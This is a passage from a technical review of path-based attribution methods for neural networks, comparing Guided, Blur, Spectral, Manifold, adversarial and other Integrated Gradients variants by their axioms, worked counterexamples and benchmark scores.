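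For $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2$, the bracket is $+1$, and the features stay together even if their final values differ. For the input $(1,2)$, both features rise equally to $(1,1)$, then $x_2$ rises alone to 2. With small enough steps, this is the serial path, which gives $x_1$ a credit of $3/2$ and $x_2$ a credit of $11/2$. The straight path gives them 2 and 5.

Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the claim that only Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry. That claim is about a single path that works for every symmetric function, while Guided IG can choose a different path for each function. However, a trained network is rarely exactly symmetric in two pixels, so the axiom hardly ever applies, and the proof gives no guarantee for pixels that are only nearly interchangeable.

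### Why linearity fails

Kapishnikov and colleagues leave the question of whether Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies additivity to further study. An example with two features is enough to settle it, again with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$.

| Model | Slopes at the baseline | Moves first | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F = x_1x_2 + x_1$ | 1, 0 | $x_2$ | 2 | 0 |
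| $G = x_1x_2 + 2x_2$ | 0, 2 | $x_1$ | 0 | 3 |
| $F + G$ | 1, 2 | $x_1$ | 1 | 4 |

Linearity would require the last row to be $(2,3)$. In $F$, feature 1 moves last and gets credit for the interaction $x_1x_2$ as well as its own term. In $F+G$ it moves first, so feature 2 gets credit for both interactions.

Guided Integrated Gradients keeps part of linearity. Multiplying a model by a constant multiplies all the slopes by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and the credits are multiplied by that factor too. More generally, applying any smooth, strictly increasing function to the output leaves the exact path unchanged, because it multiplies all the slopes at a given point by the same positive number. A two-class model therefore has the same guided path whether we explain its raw score or the probability computed from that score, although the credits differ.

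### A tiny change in the model can move all the credit

Guided IG also gives up the guarantee that models with similar slopes get similar explanations. Methods that use a fixed monotone path have this guarantee, because changing the model's slope in $x_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes that feature's credit by at most $\varepsilon\,|x_i - x_i'|$.

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Guided IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. If we add $ex_1$ for a tiny positive $e$, the slopes at the baseline become $e$ and 0, so feature 2 moves first and the credits jump to $(1+e,\, 0)$. Adding $ex_2$ instead gives $(0,\, 1+e)$. With $e = 0.001$, the outputs of these two models differ by at most 0.001 anywhere between baseline and input, but one explanation gives all the credit to feature 1 and the other gives it all to feature 2. A little extra training could have the same effect on a network where two features have nearly equal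 slopes.

Credits can also jump when the input changes slightly. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1.01)$, both features have zero slope at the baseline, so both move in the first step. Feature 2 moves slightly further because its total change is larger, so its slope is now smaller than feature 1's. It then moves all the way to its final value, and feature 1 gets nearly all the credit. At $(1.01, 1)$, feature 2 gets nearly all the credit instead.

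This also breaks demand monotonicity. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$, feature 1 gets credit of 2, but if its final value rises to 3, its credit falls to 0. The tie at the baseline causes this failure. Without ties, the route doesn't depend on the final values until some feature stops, so demand monotonicity holds for the same reason as on the serial path.

Anchors shrink the jumps. For $x_1x_2 + ex_1$ with $K$ anchors, feature 2 moves first on each segment. On segment $k$, feature 1 moves a distance of $1/(K+1)$ while feature 2 is already at $k/(K+1)$, so

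$$A_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{K+1} \frac{1}{K+1}\left(\frac{k}{K+1} + e\right) = \frac{K+2}{2(K+1)} + e .$$

| Anchors | Credit to $x_1$ (for very small $e$) | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 40 | 0.512 | 0.488 |

The jump away from $1/2$ is $1/(2(K+1))$, which is small with 20 anchors but never zero. The linearity error shrinks at a similar rate. In the earlier table, the credit to $x_1$ for $F+G$ differs from the required value by $1/(K+1)$. As the number of anchors grows, Guided IG recovers these properties only by becoming Integrated Gradients, and it also loses its ability to avoid noisy regions.

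A path can depend on the model without causing such jumps. Under the Moulin-Shenker rule, speeds vary smoothly with marginal costs as long as those costs stay away from zero, so a small change in the costs changes the path only slightly. Guided IG's credits jump because a feature either moves or stays fixed, depending on which slope is smaller.

### Changing a unit changes the route

A partial derivative is a change in output per unit of a feature, so its size depends on the unit. The sum $F + G = 2x_1x_2 + x_1 + 2x_2$ has slopes of 1 and 2 at the baseline, and its credits are $(1,4)$. If we measure feature 2 in quarter-units, its final value becomes 4 and its slope falls from 2 to 0.5. Feature 2 now moves first, and the credits become $(3,2)$.

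The effect is even larger for $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$. Both slopes are zero at the baseline, so both features take a small first step. The choice of unit then determines which feature has the smaller slope.

| Unit for feature 2 | Moves ahead | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | $x_1$ | 0 | 4 |
| Single units | neither | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Half-units | $x_2$ | 4 | 0 |

In single units, the two slopes happen to be equal all along the straight path, so Guided IG agrees with Integrated Gradients. Either change of unit gives all the credit to one feature. A finer unit makes a feature arrive later on the serial path, but Guided IG moves the feature earlier because its slope is shallower.

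The noise objective avoids this problem because it multiplies each slope by the feature's speed, which cancels the unit. The greedy rule compares slopes without multiplying by speed. Ranking features by slope times total change would restore scale invariance but lose average-cost pricing. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, feature 2 would move first because its total change is smaller, and the credits would be 215 and 1 instead of 180 and 36.

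As with the serial path, changing the features' zero points, reversing their signs or rescaling them all by the same factor has no effect, but Guided Integrated Gradients is poorly suited to tables that mix units. If preprocessing divides each colour channel by a different number, the path can depend on whether the software takes derivatives with respect to the values before or after the division.

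### How much freedom do the remaining axioms leave?

The representation theorem for attribution covers only methods that use the same average of monotone paths for every model, so it doesn't cover Guided IG. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites Friedman's theorem as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy, but its own method chooses a path based on the model's gradients. The basic rule first moves the features expected to raise the output most, which is roughly the reverse of Guided IG. For the two models in the table above, this rule is the same as the steepest-first rule that violated linearity earlier, so the theorem can't support it. The rule gives $x_1x_2 + x_1$ credits of $(1,1)$, while Guided IG gives $(2,0)$.

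Both answers satisfy completeness, dummy and NDP. These axioms allow any division of the interaction between the two features. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a monotone path can give feature 1 any credit from 0 to 1. A method that can pick a new path for each model can divide the interaction differently each time.

This freedom can be abused. Suppose a lender's risk score rises by the product of a postcode effect and an income effect, both zero at the baseline. A path that moves the postcode first gives it no credit, even though the score wouldn't have risen without it. The lender could design a method that uses this path whenever it hides the postcode's influence and another path otherwise. That method could still satisfy completeness, dummy, NDP and implementation invariance. Requiring symmetry preservation would hardly help, since few models are exactly symmetric in postcode and income. Requiring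 linearity would prevent the lender from choosing the path to suit the model.

Guided IG is much less arbitrary than this, because its published rule determines the path. But the remaining axioms do little to justify that path, so the justification has to come from the rule. Even among established methods, the choice of path makes a large difference. In one comparison, *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) found that a version of the Shapley value rated one feature up to six times as important as the other, while a second method's credits stayed relatively stable. The paper concludes that neither algorithm is better in general, and that users should ask which transition from baseline to input makes sense for their problem.

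### Does one fixed model need linearity?

The best argument for accepting these losses is that people usually want to explain one trained network. Kapishnikov and colleagues say that in practice they always compute attributions "for a given function". Someone who asks why this network classified this photograph as a house finch may not care how the credits would change if we added a second network to the first. If the straight path crosses regions where the network behaves erratically, avoiding them could matter more than consistency across models. Kapishnikov and colleagues also report better results on most of their image benchmarks.

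Sums also occur inside a single model. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted linearity so that credits would preserve any linear structure within a network. The score for a class is typically a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. On the straight path, the credits for the score are the same weighted sum of the credits for those units. With Guided IG, each unit can have its own path, so the weighted sum of the units' credits may not equal the credits for the score.

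The same problem affects comparisons between classes. Suppose that $F$ and $G$ from the earlier table are a network's scores for "fireboat" and "ferry", and a user wants to know why one score is higher than the other. The difference is $F - G = x_1 - 2x_2$, which has no interaction, so every path gives credits of 1 and −2. Subtracting Guided IG's credits for $G$ from its credits for $F$ gives 2 and −3 instead. The user can get the right credits by applying Guided IG directly to $F - G$, but not by comparing the two heat maps.

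The jumps are harder to excuse on these grounds, because they can occur even when no one adds models together. If a little retraining or a slight change in the photograph can redirect the credit, a user can't tell whether a new heat map reflects a real change in what the network relies on. Running Guided IG with different numbers of anchors would help identify such cases, since credit that depends on a near-tie should shift towards the straight-path value as anchors are added.

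## What do other data-dependent and model-dependent paths keep?

Guided IG loses linearity because it computes its path from the model's gradients. Other recent methods compute a path from the two endpoints alone, training data, the network's output gradients or its hidden layers. Like any path method, they all keep dummy and completeness when the model is smooth and the integrals are exact. But completeness applies only between the path's actual start and end points, which may not be the baseline and input the user intended. Linearity depends on whether the model influences the path. Several of the other axioms depend on whether a feature can reverse direction along the path, which most of these methods allow.

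### Paths from the two endpoints

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, build a path from the difference $\Delta = x - x'$ between the picture and the baseline. They treat each colour channel of $\Delta$ as a grid of numbers and apply the singular value decomposition, which writes any grid as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

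In each pattern $u_i v_i^\top$, every row is a multiple of one row $v_i^\top$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the pattern's strength. The $k$ strongest patterns together give the best least-squares approximation to $\Delta$ that any $k$ such patterns can give, so the path brings in the strongest first:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The weight $\phi_i$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a window of length $\omega$ that starts at $\alpha = (1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$. If $\omega = 1$, all the patterns grow together and the path is straight. Kim and colleagues use $\omega = 0.4$.

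They claim completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and a form of symmetry, and conclude that the method preserves "IG's full axiomatic guarantees". The first three claims are correct, and linearity holds as well, because the path doesn't depend on the model. But a picture of four pixels is enough to show that the method loses other guarantees. Suppose the baseline is black and three of the pixels are white:

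$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.17 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.17 & 0.28 \\ 0.28 & -0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The patterns have strengths of 1.62 and 0.62, so the first is nearly complete before the second begins. Pixel 1 (top left) rises to about 1.16, which is brighter than white, and then returns to 1. Pixel 4 (bottom right) rises to about 0.41 and then returns to black. The path is therefore not monotone, and it violates NDP. For example, the model $x_1x_4$ stays at 0 on every monotone path from this baseline to this picture, but the spectral path credits pixel 1 with 0.22 and pixel 4 with −0.22.

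Sensitivity(a) holds, because if the picture differs from the baseline in only one pixel, $\Delta$ consists of a single pattern and the path is straight.

Kim and colleagues prove that if a rotation or reflection doesn't change a classifier's output, then applying it to the picture and baseline rotates or reflects the credits in the same way. This "geometric symmetry" compares two pictures, whereas symmetry preservation compares two pixels in one picture. For the model $x_1x_2$, pixels 1 and 2 are interchangeable and both go from 0 to 1, but their credits are 0.28 and 0.72. In the mirror image, these credits swap, as geometric symmetry requires. Geometric symmetry guarantees equal credits only when the reflection leaves the picture unchanged. For example, pixels 2 and 3 mirror each other across the diagonal, so they get equal credit for $x_2x_3$.

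The proof also works for any reordering of the rows, so unlike Blur IG, the method doesn't depend on which rows are neighbours. Its strongest patterns aren't always coarse. A black-and-white checkerboard with an even number of squares per side combines a uniform grey and an alternating pattern of equal strength. The path therefore adds the finest possible detail at the same time as the overall brightness, and is straight. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition ranks patterns by strength, and that the link with coarse and fine detail is an empirical regularity of natural photographs.

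Dummy consistency fails. If we crop the bottom row, which $x_1x_2$ ignores, the remaining row is a single pattern, so the path is straight and each remaining pixel gets $1/2$. Scale invariance fails for a similar reason. If we measure pixel 3 in ever larger units, its value shrinks towards 0 and the credits of pixels 1 and 2 approach $1/2$ each. Shifting a pixel's zero point has no effect, because the shift cancels in $\Delta$. Rescaling a whole colour channel has no effect either, because only the ratios of the singular values matter.

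### Paths from training data

Few of the pictures on the straight path from black look like real photographs. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, try to keep the path among realistic pictures. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code and decodes the code back into a picture. If $g$ is the decoder and $z(t)$ is a path through the codes, they define its length as

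$$L = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt}\, g\big(z(t)\big) \right\| dt .$$

A path's length is the ordinary distance that the decoded picture travels, summed over small steps along the path. The method finds the shortest path, called a geodesic, and integrates the classifier's gradient along the decoded pictures.

This path does not depend on the classifier, so linearity and implementation invariance both hold for classifiers explained with the same autoencoder. But retraining the autoencoder from a different random start may change the path, and therefore the explanation, even if the classifier stays the same.

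Zaher and colleagues claim that their method satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Completeness holds between the autoencoder's decoded versions of the baseline and the picture, which aren't exact copies. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.02 for a black picture and 0.95 for a photograph, but 0.05 and 0.80 for the decoded versions. The credits then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.93. To reduce this gap, Zaher and colleagues add plain black and white pictures to the autoencoder's training data and train the classifier on decoded pictures. The explanation then applies to that classifier, which may differ from one trained on the original photographs.

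The sensitivity claim fails for Sensitivity(a). Suppose all realistic inputs lie on the upper half of the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The path from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ then has to follow the arc, so $x_2$ rises to 1 and returns to 0. For the product $x_1x_2$, the credits are

$$\int x_2\,dx_1 = \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad \int x_1\,dx_2 = -\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The output of the model $F = x_1 - \frac{4}{\pi}x_1x_2$ rises from −1 to 1. Only $x_1$ differs between the two endpoints, but its credit is $2 - \frac4\pi\cdot\frac\pi2 = 0$, and $x_2$ gets the full 2. The attributions for the product $x_1x_2$ alone also violate NDP, since the product is 0 whenever $x_2$ stays at 0.

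Symmetry preservation can fail even when the path is monotone. If all the data lie on the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ follows that curve, and for the model $x_1x_2$ the credits are $1/3$ for $x_1$ and $2/3$ for $x_2$. The model is symmetric in the two features, so the difference comes entirely from the data. Someone who wants to know what a model does with realistic inputs might accept this, but the heat map alone doesn't show which differences come from the model and which from the data.

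Zaher and colleagues compare their method with Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which takes a straight line through the codes instead of a geodesic. Like the geodesic, this line doesn't depend on the classifier but can reverse the direction in which a pixel changes. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes two further variants. Riemannian IG extends the method to a general class of curved spaces, and tangentially aligned IG chooses a baseline that makes the explanation line up with the data. Because the explanation depends on the model, this baseline can differ between models. When it does, linearity is lost even if every path is straight.

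### Paths from an attack on the model

The output gradient can determine the baseline as well as the path. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, consider the usual choice of baseline arbitrary and replace it with an adversarial example, an altered picture that the network misclassifies. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class at random.
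2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the wrong class's score.
3. Repeat until the network predicts the wrong class or the number of steps reaches a limit.
4. Integrate the gradient of the correct class's score along this path, from the altered picture back to the original.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they do this for 20 wrong classes and add the credits. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) also uses adversarial examples as starting points, on the grounds that the model itself then defines the baseline.

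Pan and colleagues claim sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness. Completeness holds for each attack separately, but the method sums the credits across attacks. If each of the 20 attacks lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the credits total 12, and dividing by 20 gives the average drop of 0.6.

Implementation invariance depends on what counts as the model. Suppose several networks give the correct class the same score, $x_1x_2$, but differ in the score they give a rival class. The input is $(1,1)$, and each attack takes tiny steps until the two scores are equal.

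| Rival class's score | Where the attack stops | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 - x_1$ | (0.75, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| $1.5 - x_2$ | (1, 0.75) | 0 | 0.25 |
| average of the two | (0.82, 0.82) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The explanation changes even though the score being explained doesn't, so the claim is true only for networks that agree on the scores of all classes. Linearity also fails, as the last row shows, because averaging the first two networks would require credits of 0.125 each. Even the total differs, because the attack stops at a different point.

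The argument for steepest ascent has a gap. Pan and colleagues want the shortest path through the network's last hidden layer, which should be a straight line there, and reason that following the gradient in the input space will produce it. But steepest ascent in the input space usually moves the hidden units in a different direction from steepest ascent in the hidden layer. For example, suppose the hidden units are $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = 2x_2$, and the score is $h_1 + h_2$. Steepest ascent in the hidden layer raises both units equally. In the input space the gradient is $(1,2)$, and a step in that direction raises the hidden units in the ratio 1 to 4.

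The algorithm also moves all pixels equally far, whereas the published definition uses the true gradient. If the rival's gradient is $(-1, -0.1)$ and the correct class's score is $x_1 + x_2$, the definition gives $x_1$ ten times as much credit as $x_2$, but the algorithm gives them equal credit. Moving pixels at equal absolute speed makes the method depend on units in the same way as the serial path, though the true gradient depends on units too.

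Neither version guarantees a monotone path. If the rival's score forms a winding ridge, steepest ascent follows it, and a pixel's value can rise and then fall. Sensitivity(a) can then fail, as it does on the half-circle.

### Distances built from the model's gradients

Geodesic Integrated Gradients also looks for a shortest path, but it measures distance with the gradients of the model being explained. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* defines the length of a path as

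$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\cdot\gamma'(t)\big|\,dt = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{d}{dt}F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\right| dt .$$

The length is therefore the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path. The features' contributions can cancel each other in this length, unlike in Guided IG's noise total.

The paper claims that the method retains all the axioms of Integrated Gradients. Linearity is an exception, as it was for Guided IG. The paper also claims a theorem that a path satisfies no-cancellation completeness, the requirement that the absolute credits add up to the absolute change in output, if and only if it is a geodesic. Both directions of the theorem fail:

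- For $F = 2x_1 - x_2$, the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises the output steadily from 0 to 1. Its length is 1, and no path can be shorter. But the credits are 2 and −1, so their absolute values add up to 3.
- For $F = x$, a path that goes from 0 up to 2 and back to 1 gives $x$ a credit of 1, which equals the change in output. But its length is 3, and the direct path has length 1.

The proof assumes that a geodesic always moves in the direction of the gradient. In the first example that direction is $(2,-1)$, so a path from $(0,0)$ that follows it never reaches $(1,1)$.

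The definition also allows many paths. The paper acknowledges that geodesics aren't unique where the model is flat, but they can also be non-unique elsewhere. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, every monotone path has length 1, so the straight path and both one-at-a-time paths are geodesics. The credits can be anything from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and whether the method preserves symmetry depends on which geodesic the software finds.

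One remedy the paper discusses is to add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary squared distance to the measure. This rules out many ties, but not all. If a symmetric model has a steep hill in the middle of the diagonal, two mirror-image routes around it can be equally short, and either one alone may give interchangeable features unequal credit. The extra term also makes the path depend on units. The original length depends only on outputs, so its set of shortest paths is the same in any units, but once the term is added, even doubling the model's output can change the path. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the path approaches a straight line.

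For models with few inputs, the method approximates geodesics by linking each sampled point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links under its metric. A route through other data points can reverse a feature's direction, so NDP and Sensitivity(a) aren't guaranteed. The theorem uses the correct integral, but the printed formula for the credits multiplies the slopes on each segment by the feature's total change instead of its change on that segment. For $F = x_1$ and a route with two segments, this doubles the credit.

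For images, the method bends a straight path away from steep regions by minimising an energy. The printed energy subtracts the size of the gradient, which would pull the path towards steep regions, so the sign is probably a misprint. The optimisation can shift the ends of the path slightly, and then the credits no longer add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$. The method adds a penalty to limit this drift.

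The paper suggests combining its distance with one learned from data. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG already uses information from both the model and the data, by adding a data manifold to Guided IG's selection of features, as Kim and colleagues describe it. Any such combination loses linearity in general, because part of the path still depends on the model.

### Paths from hidden layers

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, start with the original picture and a reference picture of another class. They repeatedly change the original to bring its hidden-layer activations, normally those of the last layer before the output, closer to the reference's. Each step has a fixed length and follows the gradient of the distance between the two sets of activations. The final altered picture becomes the baseline, and the method integrates the output's gradient along the path back to the original.

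The IG² paper claims completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation. To support the last two, it extends their definitions to the hidden layer, so two networks count as equivalent only if their hidden activations and outputs both agree. IG² fails the original implementation invariance axiom, which ignores hidden layers.

For example, these two networks compute the same function:

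$$\text{A: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{1}{10}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Let the input be $(1,1)$ and the reference $(0,0)$, and let the method take tiny steps with a total length of 1. In network A, both features fall together to about 0.29, and each gets a credit of 0.71. In network B, the first hidden unit is ten times as large, so reducing $x_1$ shrinks the distance much faster. The path lowers $x_1$ almost to zero before $x_2$ changes much, and the credits are about 0.99 and 0.05. With more steps, both paths would approach $(0,0)$ and the credits would agree, because the features don't interact in this function. If they did, the credits could still differ.

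Training can produce either network, because multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten doesn't change the output. A developer could also rescale the weights this way to influence the explanations without changing any predictions.

The extended symmetry axiom is similarly narrow. Zhuo and Ge say that two interchangeable features with equal values in the image also have equal values in the baseline the method finds. Their proof requires every hidden unit to keep its value when the features are swapped. In network A, the swap leaves the output unchanged but exchanges the values of the two hidden units, so the proof doesn't apply. If the reference is $(0, 0.5)$, the path runs straight toward it, and $x_1$ gets twice as much credit as $x_2$. This doesn't violate the ordinary axiom, because the two features have different baseline values.

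Kinks cause a more practical problem, as one of Zhuo and Ge's own examples shows. The function is $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, with input $(3,3)$ and reference $(0,0)$. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the larger term, so $x_2$ gets no credit, which Zhuo and Ge find counterintuitive. Their path, which here follows the output itself, first lowers $x_1$ to 2, where the two terms are equal. It then moves along the kink to $(0,1)$, and both features get credit.

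But fixed-length steps that don't land exactly on the kink zigzag across it. Each step lowers the larger term until it is below the other one. Zhuo and Ge allow two ways of matching slopes to steps, and with small steps the results are very different:

| Slope used for each step | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the point where the descent step starts | 3 | 2 | 5 |
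| at the point where the descent step ends | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smoothed maximum, exact integral | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The output falls by 3, so both published sums violate completeness, and smaller steps don't help. The first sum counts every step in full, although a step that crosses the kink lowers the output by less than its length. The second counts such steps as zero. The theorem for networks with kinks rules this out by assuming that almost no path spends time on a kink, but descending the output of a ReLU network can lead a path onto a kink and keep it there.

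## Do non-straight paths give better explanations in experiments?

Researchers who propose a new path usually support it with both axioms and benchmark scores. In image benchmarks from 2021 to 2026, blurred, guided and spectral paths mostly scored higher than a straight path from a black image. But much of their lead disappears when the straight path starts from a different baseline, and the benchmarks don't test most of the axioms that these paths give up.

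### How the tests work

Four kinds of test appear most often.

- Object overlap (AUC): people mark where the object is in a picture, and the test treats each pixel's credit as a guess that the pixel belongs to the object. The AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked region has more credit than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Softmax information curve (SIC): the test reveals the regions with the most credit first and records the probability that the network gives the class. The score is higher if the probability recovers quickly.
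- Insertion and deletion: insertion restores pixels to a blank or blurred picture in order of credit, and deletion removes them from the original in the same order. A good heat map makes the output rise quickly in the first case and fall quickly in the second. Insertion minus deletion gives a combined score called DiffID.
- Closed path: the test adds up the credits around a loop that ends at the picture where it began, and compares each pixel's total with zero.

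### Guided IG in 2021

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested Guided IG on three ImageNet networks, with 3,838 to 4,016 photographs for each. They also used 5,000 photographs from the Open Images collection and 165 retina scans given to a model that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. Every path had 200 steps. The table gives AUC scores, with a black baseline for the methods that need one.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina scans |
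|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Straight path | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| GradCAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| Straight path with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |

The edge detector compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and does not use the network, but it scores higher than the straight path on Open Images. A modest AUC is therefore weak evidence that a heat map explains the network. GradCAM, which uses the activations of a late layer instead of a path, scores higher than every plain path on ImageNet but below chance on Open Images.

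SmoothGrad averages the credits over noisy copies of the picture. On ImageNet it raises the straight path's score by 0.118, about twice as much as switching to the unanchored guided path. Combining SmoothGrad with the guided path gives 0.776, hardly better than smoothing alone, and Kapishnikov and colleagues think both methods remove the same noise. Smoothing the straight path can therefore produce a cleaner heat map without giving up linearity, because the average still uses the same paths for every model.

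On the retina scans, unanchored Guided IG does worse than the edge detector. Twenty anchors raise its score to 0.863, slightly above the straight path's, but the sample is small and the results come without margins of error.

AUC and SIC don't always rank methods the same way. With black and white baselines on Open Images, unanchored Guided IG scores higher than the straight path on AUC (0.625 versus 0.572) but lower on SIC (0.634 versus 0.694). On ImageNet with Inception, using 40 anchors lowers Guided IG's AUC from 0.738 to 0.706 but raises its SIC from 0.516 to 0.551.

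### Does a closed path have a known answer?

The closed-path test is an attempt to provide the ground truth that attribution otherwise lacks. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, Kapishnikov and colleagues drew 50 random loops from A to B to C and back to A. They applied each method to the three sides separately, added the credits and measured the total's squared distance from zero.

| Network | Straight path, error × 10⁷ | Guided IG, error × 10⁷ |
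|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 3.82 | 0.73 |
| Inception | 5.94 | 1.44 |
| ResNet | 6.71 | 1.86 |

One definition of the true credit is the average over all possible paths. For loops, which start and end at the same picture, this average is zero if each loop and its reverse get equal weight, because travelling a loop backwards flips the sign of every credit and the two cancel. This result therefore does little to answer users' question of how to divide credit for the change from one picture to a different one.

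No method that uses monotone paths can always make each feature's credits sum to zero around a loop. The model $x_1x_2$ and the loop $(0,0) \to (1,0) \to (1,1) \to (0,0)$ show why. Only one feature changes on each of the first two sides, so the credits there must be $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For the sum to be zero, the credits on the last side would have to be $(0,-1)$. But if the loop goes through $(0,1)$ instead, the credits on that same side would have to be $(-1,0)$. Symmetry preservation requires $(-1/2,-1/2)$ on that side, so the credits don't sum to zero on either loop.

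One method that always passes is to compute straight-path credits from black for A and for B, then subtract A's credits from B's. These differences cancel exactly around any loop. But this method takes the detour through zero that Sun and Sundararajan rejected.

Guided IG's error may also be lower simply because its credits are smaller. Guided IG chooses its path to keep contributions small, and the test doesn't adjust for the size of the credits, so smaller credits tend to produce smaller squared errors.

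### The 2026 results

Kim and colleagues published the largest recent set of tables, comparing Spectral IG with nine other methods on photographs from ImageNet and on collections of pets and flowers. The results below are for ImageNet with the ResNet18 network. ROAD is a removal test designed so that the shape of the removed region reveals less about the picture. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the most credit lies on the object.

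| Path | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | DiffID | ROAD | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.558 |
| Guided IG | 0.314 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 0.176 | 0.606 |
| Blur IG | 0.350 | 0.038 | 0.312 | 0.252 | 0.658 |
| Spectral IG | 0.380 | 0.038 | 0.342 | 0.267 | 0.676 |
| Manifold IG | 0.256 | 0.096 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.555 |
| Adversarial (Pan and colleagues) | 0.255 | 0.091 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.558 |
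| IG² | 0.268 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.142 | 0.536 |
| Zhang and colleagues' path | 0.328 | 0.040 | 0.288 | 0.120 | 0.509 |

Kim and colleagues tested three networks on each of the three collections, for nine settings in total. On DiffID, Spectral IG beats the straight path in all nine, Blur IG in eight and Guided IG in six. The manifold and adversarial paths each beat the straight path in only two. IG² does well on ImageNet, but on flowers with ResNet18 it scores 0.019, compared with 0.177 for the straight path.

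Rankings also change between tests. Zhang and colleagues' path comes third of ten on DiffID in the table's setting but eighth on ROAD. On overlap with bounding boxes, the straight path beats Guided IG on all three ImageNet networks. The Spectral IG paper claims its method has the best overlap on two of those networks, but its table shows the adversarial path ahead on one of them, 0.502 to 0.501.

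These results come from the people who designed Spectral IG. Other 2026 comparisons also come from researchers promoting their own methods, but those researchers have less at stake in how the older paths rank. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, ran tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. They ran insertion minus deletion twice, first ranking pixels by the size of their credit regardless of sign, and then using only the positive credits. A third test, Sensitivity-n, removes random groups of pixels and checks whether their total credit predicts the change in output.

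| Network and path | Ranked by size | Positive credits only | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, straight | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50, Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-50, Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| ViT-B/16, straight | 0.164 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, Guided IG | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| ViT-B/16, Blur IG | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.011 |

Blur IG is the best of the three when signs don't matter and the worst on Sensitivity-n, where its ResNet-50 score is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that pixel values often reverse direction on a blurring path, so the sign of a pixel's total credit may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

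Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, compared their method with ten others on six ImageNet networks. Of those ten, Blur IG did best on insertion and deletion. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.563 on insertion, against 0.415 for the straight path. They suspect that the test favours Blur IG, because both the test and Blur IG's path blur the picture. Murphy and Shrestha's insertion and deletion tests use blurring too. But Blur IG also beats the straight path on the pointing game, which doesn't alter the picture, so the shared blurring can't explain its whole lead.

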